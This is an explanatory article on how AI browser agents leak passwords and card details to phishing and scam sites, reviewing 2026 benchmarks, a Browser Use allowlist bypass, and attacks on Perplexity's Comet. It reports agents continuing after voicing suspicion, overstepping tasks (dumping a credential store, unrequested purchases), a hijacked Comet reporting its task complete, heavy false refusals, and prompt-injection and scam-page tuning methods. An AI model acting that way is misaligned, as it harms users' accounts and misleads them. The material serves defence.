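*ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) tested whether adding phrases such as "not-phishing" to a domain name makes AI models less likely to flag it. Five open-weight models were shown invented domain names that imitated 64 brands and asked whether each name called for a security alert. Some names included a phrase like "not-phishing", while others included a neutral phrase of the same length, such as "not-archived". With one prompt that included the brand's official domain, Llama 3.3 70B raised an alert for 90.2% of the names with neutral phrases but only 44.8% of the names with phrases like "not-phishing".

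The results varied widely between models and prompts. Gemma 3 27B flagged every imitation when given the same prompt and the official domain. Adding words such as "official" sometimes made models more suspicious. Splitting each name into labelled parts cut the difference for Llama from 45.3 percentage points to 19.8, but raised it for Gemma 3 12B from 23.8 to 51.9. When Chiba and colleagues repeated a question word for word, the models changed their answers in 0.4% to 6.1% of cases.

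None of the five is a leading model, and they saw only a name and no web page, so these figures may not apply to current commercial agents. But a developer who relies on a model's judgement would have to test each combination of model and prompt, and retest it after every update. Letting the model supply the official domain would also be a mistake, because when asked for it from memory, the models gave the right one for between 54 and 61 of the 64 brands.

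Code can also get the comparison wrong. Browser Use, one of the agents that Shapira and colleagues attacked, lets developers restrict an agent to an allowlist of domains. In 2025, researchers from ARIMLABS.AI found a way around the list while reviewing the source code by hand, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025).

According to the advisory, which the open-source vulnerability database OSV reproduces as *PYSEC-2026-300*, the program took the part of the URL that can contain a username, password, host and port. To remove the port, it kept only the text before the first colon. But if the address contains a username and password, the first colon comes after the username, so the program checked the username against the allowlist while the browser went to the host. An attacker could put an allowed domain in the username and send the agent anywhere, including to services on its own computer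 or internal network.

The program used a standard parser, which provides the host as a separate value, but then extracted the host with its own code. Version 0.1.45 fixed the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 4.0 out of 10, or medium. The ratings in the advisory give a score of 9.3, or critical. The higher score seems more appropriate where the allowlist is the main barrier between an agent and internal systems.

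Other parts of the function were sound. It rejected any address it couldn't parse. When matching subdomains, it required a dot before the allowed domain, so notoakmere.example could not pass as a subdomain of oakmere.example. But there was no allowlist by default, and unless the developer set one, the agent could visit any site.

An allowlist can also be too broad. An entry that covers everything under github.io allows pages made by anyone with a GitHub account. Some firewalls use the Public Suffix List to reject such entries, according to the list's website.

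### Sign-in through another company

Some suppliers let customers sign in with a Google or Microsoft account. The supplier's site sends the browser to Google or Microsoft, the identity provider, which checks the password and sends the browser back. A check that allows only the supplier's domain will block this legitimate sign-in.

The software should tie each trusted destination to a credential instead of to the whole task. The agent may enter the Google password only at Google's sign-in host, never on the supplier's page. When the browser returns to the supplier, the software checks the supplier's domain before the agent enters card details there. The software should read the address from the browser, not from a screenshot, because a page can display a convincing picture of a sign-in window, including a fake address bar.

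An agent should enter a Google password only on Google's exact sign-in host, because Google also hosts pages made by members of the public. Netcraft found that Perplexity had recommended a fake Wells Fargo login page on Google Sites, at sites.google.com. A check that accepted any address under google.com would have let the agent enter a Google password on that page. All Google Sites pages at that address share one host, so comparing hosts cannot distinguish honest pages from fraudulent ones, and the agent should not enter passwords on any of them.

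### Firms with several domains

Companies often own domains that look like imitations. Mashood and Nabeel give the example of google-web.com, which belongs to Google. Companies register such names to keep criminals from getting them, or to use them for new products and regional services. No public registry lists them all.

Mashood and Nabeel asked four models whether particular domains belonged to 36 heavily phished brands. Without tools, the models recognised only 8% to 26% of the domains that belonged to the brands. Access to WHOIS, the public record of who registered a domain, helped considerably. The best combination of model and tools recognised 80% and wrongly accepted only one of 1,795 other domains. However, the researchers had used WHOIS records to compile much of their answer key, which probably made the lookup seem more reliable than it is. Many owners also use privacy services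 to keep their names out of WHOIS.

An agent needs to list only the few domains where a company accepts sign-ins or payments, not every domain the company owns. A name that Google bought to keep from criminals is unlikely to be one of them. If Oakmere Bank moves its card service to a new domain, the check will reject that domain until the user adds it to the list. The user can first confirm the change through the bank's existing site or the phone number on the card. This takes a few minutes and should rarely be necessary.

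A supplier may send customers to a payment processor's domain to enter their card details, and the user can add that domain as a trusted destination for the card. But a fraudulent merchant may have an account with the same processor, so a genuine processor's address doesn't prove that the money will go to the supplier. The user should start from the supplier's verified site and check the payee's name and the amount before paying.

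## How often agents give passwords to the wrong site

An agent without that check in its code relies on its model to judge each page. Several research teams measured in 2026 how often the model gets this wrong. Their results range from a few per cent to more than 80%, depending largely on the agent's task and the information it had.

The leak rate is the share of phishing trials in which an agent sends protected information to the wrong destination. The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate trials in which it fails to complete the requested submission. A low leak rate means little without the false-refusal rate, because an agent that never fills in forms would have a leak rate of zero even though it couldn't do tasks such as paying invoices.

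### How CredLeakBench works

CredLeakBench, the test by Ahmed and colleagues, measures both. It has 15 invented services, including banks, clinics and government offices. The agent holds made-up passwords, identity numbers and card details for them.

Each phishing case contains one of eight clues. Five are in the site's address, as in the Oakmere Bank examples: a misspelling, a wrong ending, a raw IP address, a look-alike character or a misleading subdomain. The sixth is branding that doesn't match the page's host. The other two use the right host but an unsafe connection, either plain http or a page with a certificate warning. Each phishing case has a legitimate counterpart with the same service and wording but the genuine address.

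In the first setting, the user gives the agent a link and asks it to sign in. In the second, the agent has details for all the accounts, and the user asks it only to sort an inbox. One message in the inbox leads to a fake or genuine login page. Software compares what the agent submits with the stored values, so an agent's claim that it was careful doesn't affect the score.

The table gives the results as percentages. The "without plain http" column shows the average for the other seven clues, and Llama's last three figures are averages across the types of safety guidance tested.

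| Model | Asked to sign in: leak rate | Without plain http | False refusal | Sorting an inbox: leak rate | False refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 10 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 23 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 33 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 41 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9 | 44 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 |
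| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 64 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 76 | 12.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 |

When the user asked the agent to log in, even the best model gave information to an unauthorised page in about one in five phishing trials. Some fake sites had a second page that asked for identity or financial details, and agents that had submitted the password generally filled in that page too.

All seven models leaked passwords less often when sorting an inbox, mainly because they signed in to far fewer sites of any kind. Opus 4.8 is the extreme case, with a leak rate of 1.8% but no submission in 88.3% of the legitimate trials. The second figure may make the model look worse than it is, because the benchmark counts every legitimate trial without a submission as a false refusal, even if the agent told the user about the message. Many people who ask for help with their email would not want the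 agent to sign in to their clinic's website without being asked.

### Which fakes get through

A good part of the leaks happened over plain http. When asked to sign in over an unencrypted connection, the five commercial models submitted information in 87.5% to 93.8% of cases. This is unsafe, but the host was correct, so it is a different failure from giving a password to a criminal's website. Without the http cases, the leak rates still range from about 10% to 76%. Without the certificate-warning cases as well, which leaves only pages with the wrong identity, the range is about 12% to 75%.

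All of Opus's leaks while sorting the inbox involved plain http and occurred when the researchers had supplied the official domains, so Opus probably checked only that the host matched.

A wrong domain ending was among the hardest of the other clues. Opus leaked the password in 43.8% of those cases, but in only 9.4% of the cases with a misspelled address. This is partly because the services were fictional. The model had no way to determine whether Kestrel Credit uses kestrel-credit.example or kestrel-credit.invalid unless it was given the address, and in half of the trials it wasn't. A model might have learned a famous bank's address in training, but Netcraft's tests showed that this is unreliable for smaller banks.

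CredLeakBench is also a text simulator. The agents received the address, the page's words and the form fields, but no logos or screenshots. They could open pages, submit forms and, in the inbox trials, reply to emails. A real browser might stop some of these logins with a full-page warning, but a page that looks like the real one might fool an agent that the text version didn't. The ranking of the clues is therefore more useful than any single percentage.

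### What one leak in five means over several emails

An agent will probably encounter more than one phishing page. If each encounter independently has the same chance *p* of leaking a password, the chance of at least one leak in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Sonnet 5's rate of 19.9%, the chance over five encounters is 1 − 0.801⁵, or about 67%. At the 10% rate that excludes plain http, it is about 42%.

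Real encounters are unlikely to be independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Sonnet leaked passwords in none of the look-alike cases but in 87.5% of the plain http cases. It might therefore resist five emails that all rely on look-alike characters, yet could leak a password every time if all five exploited one of its weaknesses. This clustering makes it more likely than the formula suggests that an agent will never leak a password, but it also means that one that leaks once will probably leak again.

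The benchmark's mix of cases is also artificial, because each of the eight clues appears equally often, while criminals choose whatever works. Phishers can easily get a certificate, so plain http probably appears in far fewer than one in eight phishing emails. Spam filters will also remove some messages before the agent reads them. The 67% is therefore best used to illustrate how soon a rate that looks tolerable for one login becomes intolerable over repeated logins, rather than to forecast the risk to a real mailbox.

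### Logins that the task never needed

In CredLeakBench's first setting, the agents were told to sign in. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary tasks, such as finding information or comparing products, in which only the attacker prompted the agent to sign in. The researchers copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each, saying that signing in was necessary to continue. The pop-up led to a login page they controlled. A program wrote the pop-up text to suit each page and revised it when it failed to persuade two test models. The program had no information about what the user would later ask the agent to do.

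Across 1,175 tasks, the agents clicked the false login link in 93% of cases and entered sensitive information in 86%. All the agents used the Browser Use framework, with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model. When the researchers kept GPT-4o and changed the framework, the average across three frameworks was 79%. They also tested each page nine times against each of the four models, and every page succeeded at least once.

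These rates are much higher than CredLeakBench's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Guo and colleagues tuned their pop-ups in advance, used older models, and included no genuine logins, so they didn't measure how often a cautious agent wrongly refuses. Warning the agent and separately checking its actions reduced the leaks but didn't stop them. The agents could leak these details only because the user had supplied them as background, although the tasks didn't need them.

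In *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues studied a wider range of tricks, which they call AgentBait. Their 500 tasks included surveys, job applications and online shopping, on pages with bait such as a prize, an official-looking notice or an extra step at the end of a form. Five open-source frameworks, all running GPT-4o, did what the attacker wanted in 67.5% of cases on average. The attacks succeeded most often at getting agents to grant permissions, such as access to a camera (80.9%), and least often at getting them to give away card or identity numbers (56.4%).

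In one experiment that helps explain why agents comply, the researchers added a request for extra information to the end of a course registration form. The attack succeeded 55.0% of the time when the page gave no explanation, 78.4% when it described the extra fields as the next step in registering for that course, and 48.4% when it named a different course. A request seems to work best when it looks like part of the job the user assigned, as a login page does to an agent trying to pay an invoice.

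Urgency, a standard tactic in scams against people, matters less. In AgentBait, it was on average the weakest of the five kinds of bait, although it was the strongest against Browser Use. In CredLeakBench, six of the seven models leaked less when the user claimed to be in a hurry than when the request was neutral.

### Agents that suspect a scam and carry on

A natural safeguard is to have the agent stop when it thinks a site is suspicious. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that works, using its own benchmark, Scammer4U, of 91 scam sites and ten honest ones. The researchers ran about 7,500 sessions with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and published in advance which results would count against their claims.

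Without any privacy guidance, the agents sent critical data, such as a password, card number or social security number, to the scam sites in 72.7% of sessions. A one-line reminder reduced this to 62.4%, and a phishing checklist reduced it to 51.9%. With the strictest prompt, which instructed the agent to stop before every submission and consider whether the site was safe, the rate was still 49.4%.

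Even with that prompt, agents that had called the site suspicious went on to leak critical data in 35.9% of sessions. The rate was 30.2 percentage points higher in sessions where the agent voiced no suspicion. Suspicion is therefore a useful sign, but software that waits for the agent to express it will miss many leaks. Roy and colleagues conclude that a check outside the model's control should intercept the submission itself.

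In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap with newer models. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, such as fake shops and investment schemes, and 53 legitimate ones. Six models completed the fraudulent transaction in 11% to 35% of cases. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models recognised 97% of the fraudulent sites, and 95% of those that had deceived them. In 45% of the cases where an agent went ahead, it had already mentioned a specific problem with the site. It usually justified continuing by saying that the user had asked for the task.

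In ScamWorld, however, the agents were much more careful with passwords than with money. They went along with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. This seems to contradict CredLeakBench. Better models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-5.6 Luna. It was deceived least often of the six models in ScamWorld, yet it leaked credentials in about half of CredLeakBench's phishing trials when asked to sign in.

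The results probably differ because the agents had different evidence to go on. Wu, Liu and colleagues made sure that each scam site displayed a warning sign, such as an absurd fee or an implausible return, before the agent's final action. Hiding the web address from the agents barely changed the results, and only 3.2% of the responses that identified a scam relied on the address alone. In CredLeakBench, the address is often the only thing wrong. A good copy of a bank's login page is much more like the CredLeakBench cases, so ScamWorld's 2% offers little reassurance about it.

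### Tests on a commercial browser

All of these experiments used agents that the researchers had assembled themselves. In 2025, the security firm Guardio tested a product that people can install, Perplexity's Comet. In *Scamlexity*, Guardio describes building a fake Walmart shop and telling Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet refused or asked the user to complete the checkout, but in others it filled in the saved address and card details and placed the order without asking. Guardio doesn't report the number of runs, so the failure rate is unknown.

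In a second test, Guardio sent an email that claimed to be from a Wells Fargo manager but came from a new ProtonMail address. The email linked to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link, treated the page as genuine and prompted the user to enter their login. In this case the user still had to enter the password, but would have done so on the assistant's recommendation and without seeing the sender's odd address.

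Guardio followed this up in March 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). Its *AgenticBlabbering* reports that Comet's traffic revealed a running commentary on what the agent saw and what made it hesitate. Guardio fed this commentary to a program that rewrote a scam page until Comet stopped hesitating. In less than four minutes, the program produced a page that fooled Comet. Benchmarks with a fixed set of pages don't test for this kind of attack, in which a criminal can refine a scam page on their own copy of a product before using it on other people.

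These demonstrations concern one product, and Guardio sells protection against scams. They prove that the failures can happen in a commercial browser but provide very little evidence of how often they do.

Browsers' built-in blocklists offer only partial protection. Comet's Google Safe Browsing, which warns about known dangerous sites, flagged neither the fake shop nor the phishing page. Wu, Liu and colleagues cite research showing that Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing websites. It takes an average of 4.5 days to flag them, by which time many victims will have opened the email.

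### Finding the real site after refusing the fake one

A phishing email may be about a bill that the user really owes, so the third part of CredLeakBench tests whether an agent can ignore the phishing link and sign in at the genuine address. The researchers put that address either in the agent's account records or in an older, genuine email.

Depending on the model, agents managed this without leaking anything in 0% to 27.7% of the 672 cases where it was possible. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate, but it leaked in 10.4% of cases and did neither in the remaining 61.9%. Five of the seven models succeeded more often when the records contained a complete sign-in address than when they had to find a domain in old mail. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 38.1% of cases with the complete address and 17.3% with the domain.

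Opus 4.8 never leaked the password in these cases and never reached the genuine site. In the full set of 768 trials, it ignored the message 46 times and raised it with the user in the other 722. Many bank account owners would prefer this to an agent that finds the genuine site and signs in on its own. But the bill stays unpaid, so such an agent is useful only if somebody reads its reports.

### Which help makes agents safer without making them useless

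Ahmed and colleagues also varied the help the agent received and the wording of the user's request. The table shows the effects on two of the models when the user asked for a login. The first four rows are averages over all wordings, and the last two are averages over all kinds of help.

| Help or wording | GPT-5-mini: leak rate | False refusal | Opus 4.8: leak rate | False refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
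| No added help | 71.9% | 25.0% | 46.9% | 18.8% |
| General advice to act safely | 70.3% | 21.9% | 53.6% | 7.8% |
| Official domain, with an instruction to compare | 22.4% | 1.6% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool that checks the address | 18.8% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Neutral request | 59.9% | 0.0% | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Cautious request | 9.4% | 46.9% | 10.9% | 25.0% |

General advice had almost no effect. Giving the agent the official domain and telling it to compare that with the site's domain made both models safer and more useful, as it did for five of the seven models overall. The clearest exception was Llama 3.1, whose false refusals rose from 5.2% to 15.6%.

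Cautious wording, such as asking the agent to make sure that the link belongs to the company, reduced leaks just as sharply but made GPT-5-mini refuse nearly half of the legitimate logins. It seems to have refused because it had nothing to check the link against. GPT-5-mini refused 32 of the 256 legitimate requests in a run, and the published breakdowns imply that in at least 28 of those cases the request was cautious but the agent had neither an official domain nor a checking tool. Stopping was reasonable in those cases, because the user had asked for a check that the agent couldn't perform.

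The effect was worse when agents sorted an inbox. With cautious instructions, the five commercial models leaked in no more than 3.1% of phishing trials, but they completed at most 4.2% of the legitimate ones. A written rule that account details may go only to the official domain had mixed results on this task. GPT-5.6 Luna leaked less and made fewer false refusals. Gemini 3.6 Flash also leaked less, but its false refusals rose from 31.2% to 87.5%.

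A warning interferes less with legitimate tasks when the page itself contains evidence of a scam. In ScamWorld, three models were deceived 24 percentage points less often when the request included a sentence telling the agent that some websites may be scams and to check before paying or sharing details. They completed only 3 points fewer of the legitimate tasks. The sentence is therefore worth including when an agent is shopping, but it's a poor defence against a perfect copy of a login page.

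1Password, which sells a password manager, reports an even larger gain from a longer text. Its 1,200-word guide to recognising threats reduced critical failures on a benchmark from 65 to 2. The company wrote both the guide and the benchmark, so the result needs to be confirmed on cases written by someone else. The failure count also doesn't measure how much legitimate work the guide prevented.

Checks outside the agent's main model can also prevent many attacks. For AgentBait, Wu, Hong and colleagues built Supervisor, a module that examines each action before the browser carries it out. It checks whether the page contradicts what the user has said and whether the action goes beyond the task. Supervisor cut successful attacks by 78.1% relative to no defence, while completion of 500 harmless tasks fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. Another checker, AGrail, cut attacks by 63.9% but reduced completion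 to 72.4%. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt reduced completion very little but gave the least protection. The tests favoured Supervisor because the user's background information often contained the fact that exposed the trick, such as a statement that the real application form requires no sensitive data. Its designers also didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it.

Most of the help that improved both rates gave the agent, or a program monitoring it, a reliable fact to compare with the page. For logins, that fact is the official address. With the official domain or the checking tool, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 still leaked passwords in 12.0% to 12.5% of phishing cases. Plain http accounts for one in eight of these cases (12.5%), so most of the remaining leaks were probably passwords sent to the right host without encryption. Enforcing the https rule in code would prevent those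 leaks regardless of the model's output.

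## Entering passwords and submitting forms

An agent can send a card number to somebody else even on a supplier's genuine payment page. The address bar shows where the page came from, but the form may send the data to a different address, and the page can change while the agent is deciding what to do.

### Where a form sends its data

Suppose a supplier called Tarn Paper takes payments through a form at pay.tarnpaper.example. The page's code sets the form's target, the address that receives the contents when someone presses the button. The target is usually on the same site, but the page's author can choose any address, and the screen doesn't show which one.

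A script can intercept the click and send the data somewhere other than the form's target, or copy each character as the agent types it. Scripts that a shop loads from an advertising or analytics company usually have the same access to the page as the shop's own scripts, so a criminal may need to compromise only one of those companies. Guo and colleagues, who built the fake login pop-ups, cite earlier research in which malicious scripts and browser extensions could read passwords after autofill had entered them.

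Many online shops put a payment processor's form in a frame, which is a separate page embedded in the visible one. The address bar shows the shop's address, while the processor receives the card number. This is normally legitimate, but a malicious advertisement can also use a frame to display a fake login form on a genuine page, so the software has to check the address of the frame that contains the field.

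The server that receives the form can also redirect the browser to another address. After most redirects, the browser opens the new address without the form's contents, but redirects numbered 307 and 308 make it send the contents there too. Inspecting the page beforehand won't reveal this. Only software that monitors the browser's requests can stop it from sending the contents again.

The software should compare the domains of the page, frame and form target with the trusted destination before it fills in anything, because a script can read a password as soon as it is entered. It should compare them again immediately before submitting the form.

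### What can change in ten seconds

In this invented example, a tampered script changes the form's target while the model is planning its next action.

| Time | What happens | Address bar | Form's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The software checks the page and the model starts planning | `pay.tarnpaper.example` | `pay.tarnpaper.example` |
| 4 s | The script changes the target | `pay.tarnpaper.example` | `account-check.test` |
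| 9.9 s | A second check would find the new target and stop the payment | `pay.tarnpaper.example` | `account-check.test` |
| 10 s | Without that check, the agent clicks "Pay" and a criminal receives the card number | `pay.tarnpaper.example` | `account-check.test` |

A web page can change between the moment an agent reads it and the moment it clicks, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine pages that changed on a fixed schedule and on five real websites. Seven agents clicked at screen coordinates, so when a pop-up appeared over the intended button, they clicked the pop-up. The other three selected the button through the page's structure and avoided that mistake. But all ten bought a $700 ticket despite the user's $600 limit, because the price had been $500 when they checked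 it.

Warning the model to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then wrote a small program that recorded changes to the page during planning and cancelled the action if it found any. The program prevented the failure in all 14 cases, each run ten times, but was tested with only one agent framework. It cut the vulnerable gap from roughly ten seconds to 0.13 seconds and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Harmless updates such as a new advertisement can also trigger it, so it could constantly interrupt the user on a busy page.

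For a form, instead of monitoring the whole page, the software can compare only the addresses of the page, frame and form target, the signed-in account, the field values and the amount. Developers who monitor the whole page should include the form's target, which isn't among the attributes that Jiang and colleagues list as examples. Neither approach catches a script that silently copies what the agent types, so the user still depends on the site's own security.

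### Four ways to give an agent a password

| Method | What the model sees | What decides where the password goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The password | The model's judgement | Copies remain in logs and stored conversations |
| Vault the model can read | Any password it looks up | The model's judgement | One mistake can expose the whole vault |
| Password manager that fills the field | Normally only that the field is full | Code that matches the domain | An unlocked manager can serve a hijacked agent |
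| User takes over | Nothing, if the agent stops observing | The user's judgement | Somebody has to be there and recognise a fake page |

Typing a password into the prompt is the worst choice. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that the software around a model copies what enters the model's context into systems that store and retrieve information. The user may never find out how many copies exist. The leak rates above show that the model can also type the password into the wrong site.

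A vault keeps the password out of the original prompt, but this helps little if the model can look it up. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes a credential manager that is itself a language model. Its instructions forbid it to reveal passwords in any form, even encoded or in an error message. The rules are sensible, but the model has to interpret and follow them while it has access to the passwords.

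*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes a test by the identity-management company Okta. Its researchers gave a credential-management tool to an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and asked it to fill in an inquiry form for an invented pie shop. The form asked for an email address. The agent entered its entire credential store in that field, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token, although nobody had asked for them.

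The model was dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is very limited evidence about leading products. In the same series of tests, agents using Anthropic's Claude models often noticed suspicious requests. But one running Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a Wi-Fi password and sent it to an attacker over Telegram, because the user had chosen "always allow" for some items in Apple's password store. Kirk and Daly also describe an agent that disclosed a Gmail access token and then warned that the user should revoke it.

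Ordinary code could have stopped the pie-shop leak. A program with access to the stored secrets can search each form before submission and block it if it would send a secret to a domain other than the one that secret belongs to. An attacker could get around a simple search by having the agent encode the password first, so it is safer never to give the model the password.

A password manager can keep the password separate from the agent. It fills in the password itself if the site's address matches the one saved with the login. *CapSeal* (2026) applies the same principle, "use without export", to other secrets that agents use. The developer also has to keep the filled-in password out of the agent's observations. Otherwise the agent might press a "show password" button and capture the password in its next screenshot.

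The user can also take over and type the password. The agent should stop taking screenshots and reading the page until the user hands back control. This works well for a valuable account that the user rarely signs in to. The user should check the page's address before typing, because the agent may recommend a phishing page, as Comet did in Guardio's test.

### Passkeys stop at the sign-in

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device or password manager holds the private key, and the website holds the matching public key. A sign-in at Oakmere Bank has four steps:

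1. The bank's server sends the browser a random challenge.
2. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the domain it is actually visiting, and the user approves its use, typically with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
3. The private key signs a response that includes the challenge and the page's origin.
4. The bank verifies the signature and the origin before it starts a session.

If the agent opens oakmore.example, a look-alike of the bank's site, the browser finds no passkey for that domain. A criminal can't get around this by forwarding the real bank's challenge, because the browser won't use the bank's passkey on another domain. Even if the fake page fools the agent, the agent has no password to type into it. This protection fails if the bank also accepts a password and the agent has it.

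After a user signs in with a passkey, a hijacked agent can use the open session without needing the passkey again. A site can reduce this risk for payments by requiring the passkey again and showing the user the payee and amount.

A person normally has to be present to approve a passkey. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) says that agents cannot use passkeys directly and proposes an equivalent in which a person signs a mandate limiting what the agent may do. This is a research design, so for now the user should complete the passkey step.

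### Chrome's confirmations

According to Parker, the Gemini model in Chrome has no direct access to the passwords in Google Password Manager, and Chrome prompts the user for permission before it signs in to a site with one of them. Chrome also prompts the user before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services.

The protection for purchases and messages is less certain. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. The software first has to recognise that an action is a purchase, and Google says it is still improving its accuracy on edge cases. The agent might therefore complete a purchase on an unusual checkout page without asking. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use.

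### How Comet opened a 1Password account

1Password fills a login only on a site that matches the saved address. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that got around this by sending Perplexity's Comet to the real 1Password website. The researchers hid instructions below the meeting details in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to deal with the meeting, Comet opened 1Password's web app, and 1Password signed it in automatically because the browser extension was unlocked. In the configuration Zenity tested, the extension could stay unlocked for eight hours.

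Comet opened an entry, revealed the password, and sent it to the researchers by visiting a web address that contained it. In a second demonstration, Comet changed the account's password, using the extension to fill in the old one. It also collected the account's Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires on a new device. Comet then reported that it had completed the user's task. Multi-factor authentication on the 1Password account would have stopped the attackers from signing in afterwards, but not from stealing individual entries.

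Zenity Labs reported the attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that the problem was not a vulnerability in its product. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) makes the same argument on the company's behalf. It says that the encryption was not broken and that the agent did only what a signed-in user could do. That is correct, but the user can still lose the account. The advisory also points out that the extension can fill or open only one item at a time. This limit doesn't protect the user after a full takeover, because the attacker can then sign in and read everything.

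1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to its web app. Hall and Sen also advise users to lock the extension when they leave the computer or browse untrusted content. Before filling in card or contact details, 1Password can show a confirmation that a web page cannot hide or cover. Users can turn on the same confirmation for logins.

In February 2026, Perplexity improved its detection of this attack, required more confirmations, and let users block the agent from chosen sites. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the findings on 3 March. Zenity considers the site block the strongest of Perplexity's changes because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. At publication, users still had to set up the site block and 1Password's new protections themselves. Anyone who uses an agent alongside a password manager should block the manager's website, turn off automatic sign-in, and require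 confirmation before every fill.

### One-time codes in the mailbox

An emailed one-time code adds no protection against a hijacked agent that can read the mailbox, as the Black Hat demonstration with Claude in Chrome showed. Password resets have the same weakness. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, one malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox were enough to take over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack used a second copy of Claude to carry out the password resets, and worked even in "ask before acting" mode. Zenity sells security for AI agents and gives no success rate, but the attack requires only access to a mailbox and a "forgotten password" link.

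A passkey or an authenticator app on a separate phone is better than codes emailed to a mailbox the agent can open. Codes sent by text message don't help if the messages also appear in a browser tab, and neither do codes stored beside the password in an unlocked password manager. If a site offers only emailed codes, the user can have them sent to a mailbox that the agent cannot open.

Verification codes also cause problems in legitimate tasks. All ten agents that Jiang and colleagues tested failed when a code expired while the model was planning. Repeated attempts could lock the account, so the user should enter the code.

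### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent may use the wrong account on the right site. The office manager might have one Tarn Paper login for the office and another for home. Both logins are for the same domain, so domain matching can't distinguish them. Just before submitting a form, the software should read the account name from the page and compare it with the one in the user's request. If the page doesn't show an account name, the agent should open the account settings or ask the user.

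Agents can also enter more personal information than a form needs. For example, an agent told to complete a form may fill in an optional birth date. Some fields are in the page's structure but invisible to the user, and Guo and colleagues cite research showing that browser autofill can enter data in them. The agent should receive only the details the task requires, leave optional fields empty by default, and never fill a field the user can't see.

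Duplicate submissions can happen when a page responds slowly. The agent clicks "Pay", sees no confirmation, and clicks again, even though the server accepted the first payment. Before trying again, the agent should look for the order in the account's history or a receipt in the user's email. If neither shows whether the payment went through, the user should contact the seller. Website developers can prevent duplicate payments by giving each payment a unique reference and accepting that reference only once.

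The agent may also add something the user never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance, went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed about 40% of the unwanted ones. Twelve of the 34 let the agent read their recent bank transactions.

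### What a confirmation prompt should show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask little more than "Allow this action?" A useful prompt for Tarn Paper's invoice would contain the following:

- Receiving domain: tarnpaper.example, which matches the saved address
- Account: Tarn Paper customer account for accounts@office.example
- Fields: card ending 4417, billing address and invoice number
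- Amount: £184.20, paid once
- Reversibility: no cancellation after submission; the supplier must agree to a refund

The browser or another trusted program should take the details in the approval prompt from the form itself, because a hijacked model could describe a harmless action and submit a different one. The program should show the prompt outside the web page, where the agent can't click the approval button. If any detail changes after approval, the program should ask again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo.

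*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such details help. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 actions, half of them unsafe. One unsafe action was emailing an approved auditor an attachment containing data the user had forbidden the agent to send.

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
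|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two prompts (7.9 percentage points) included zero. Hossain and colleagues made unsafe requests far more common than they are in daily life, which probably kept people alert. Even so, people who saw the best prompt let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

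### When people stop reading the prompts

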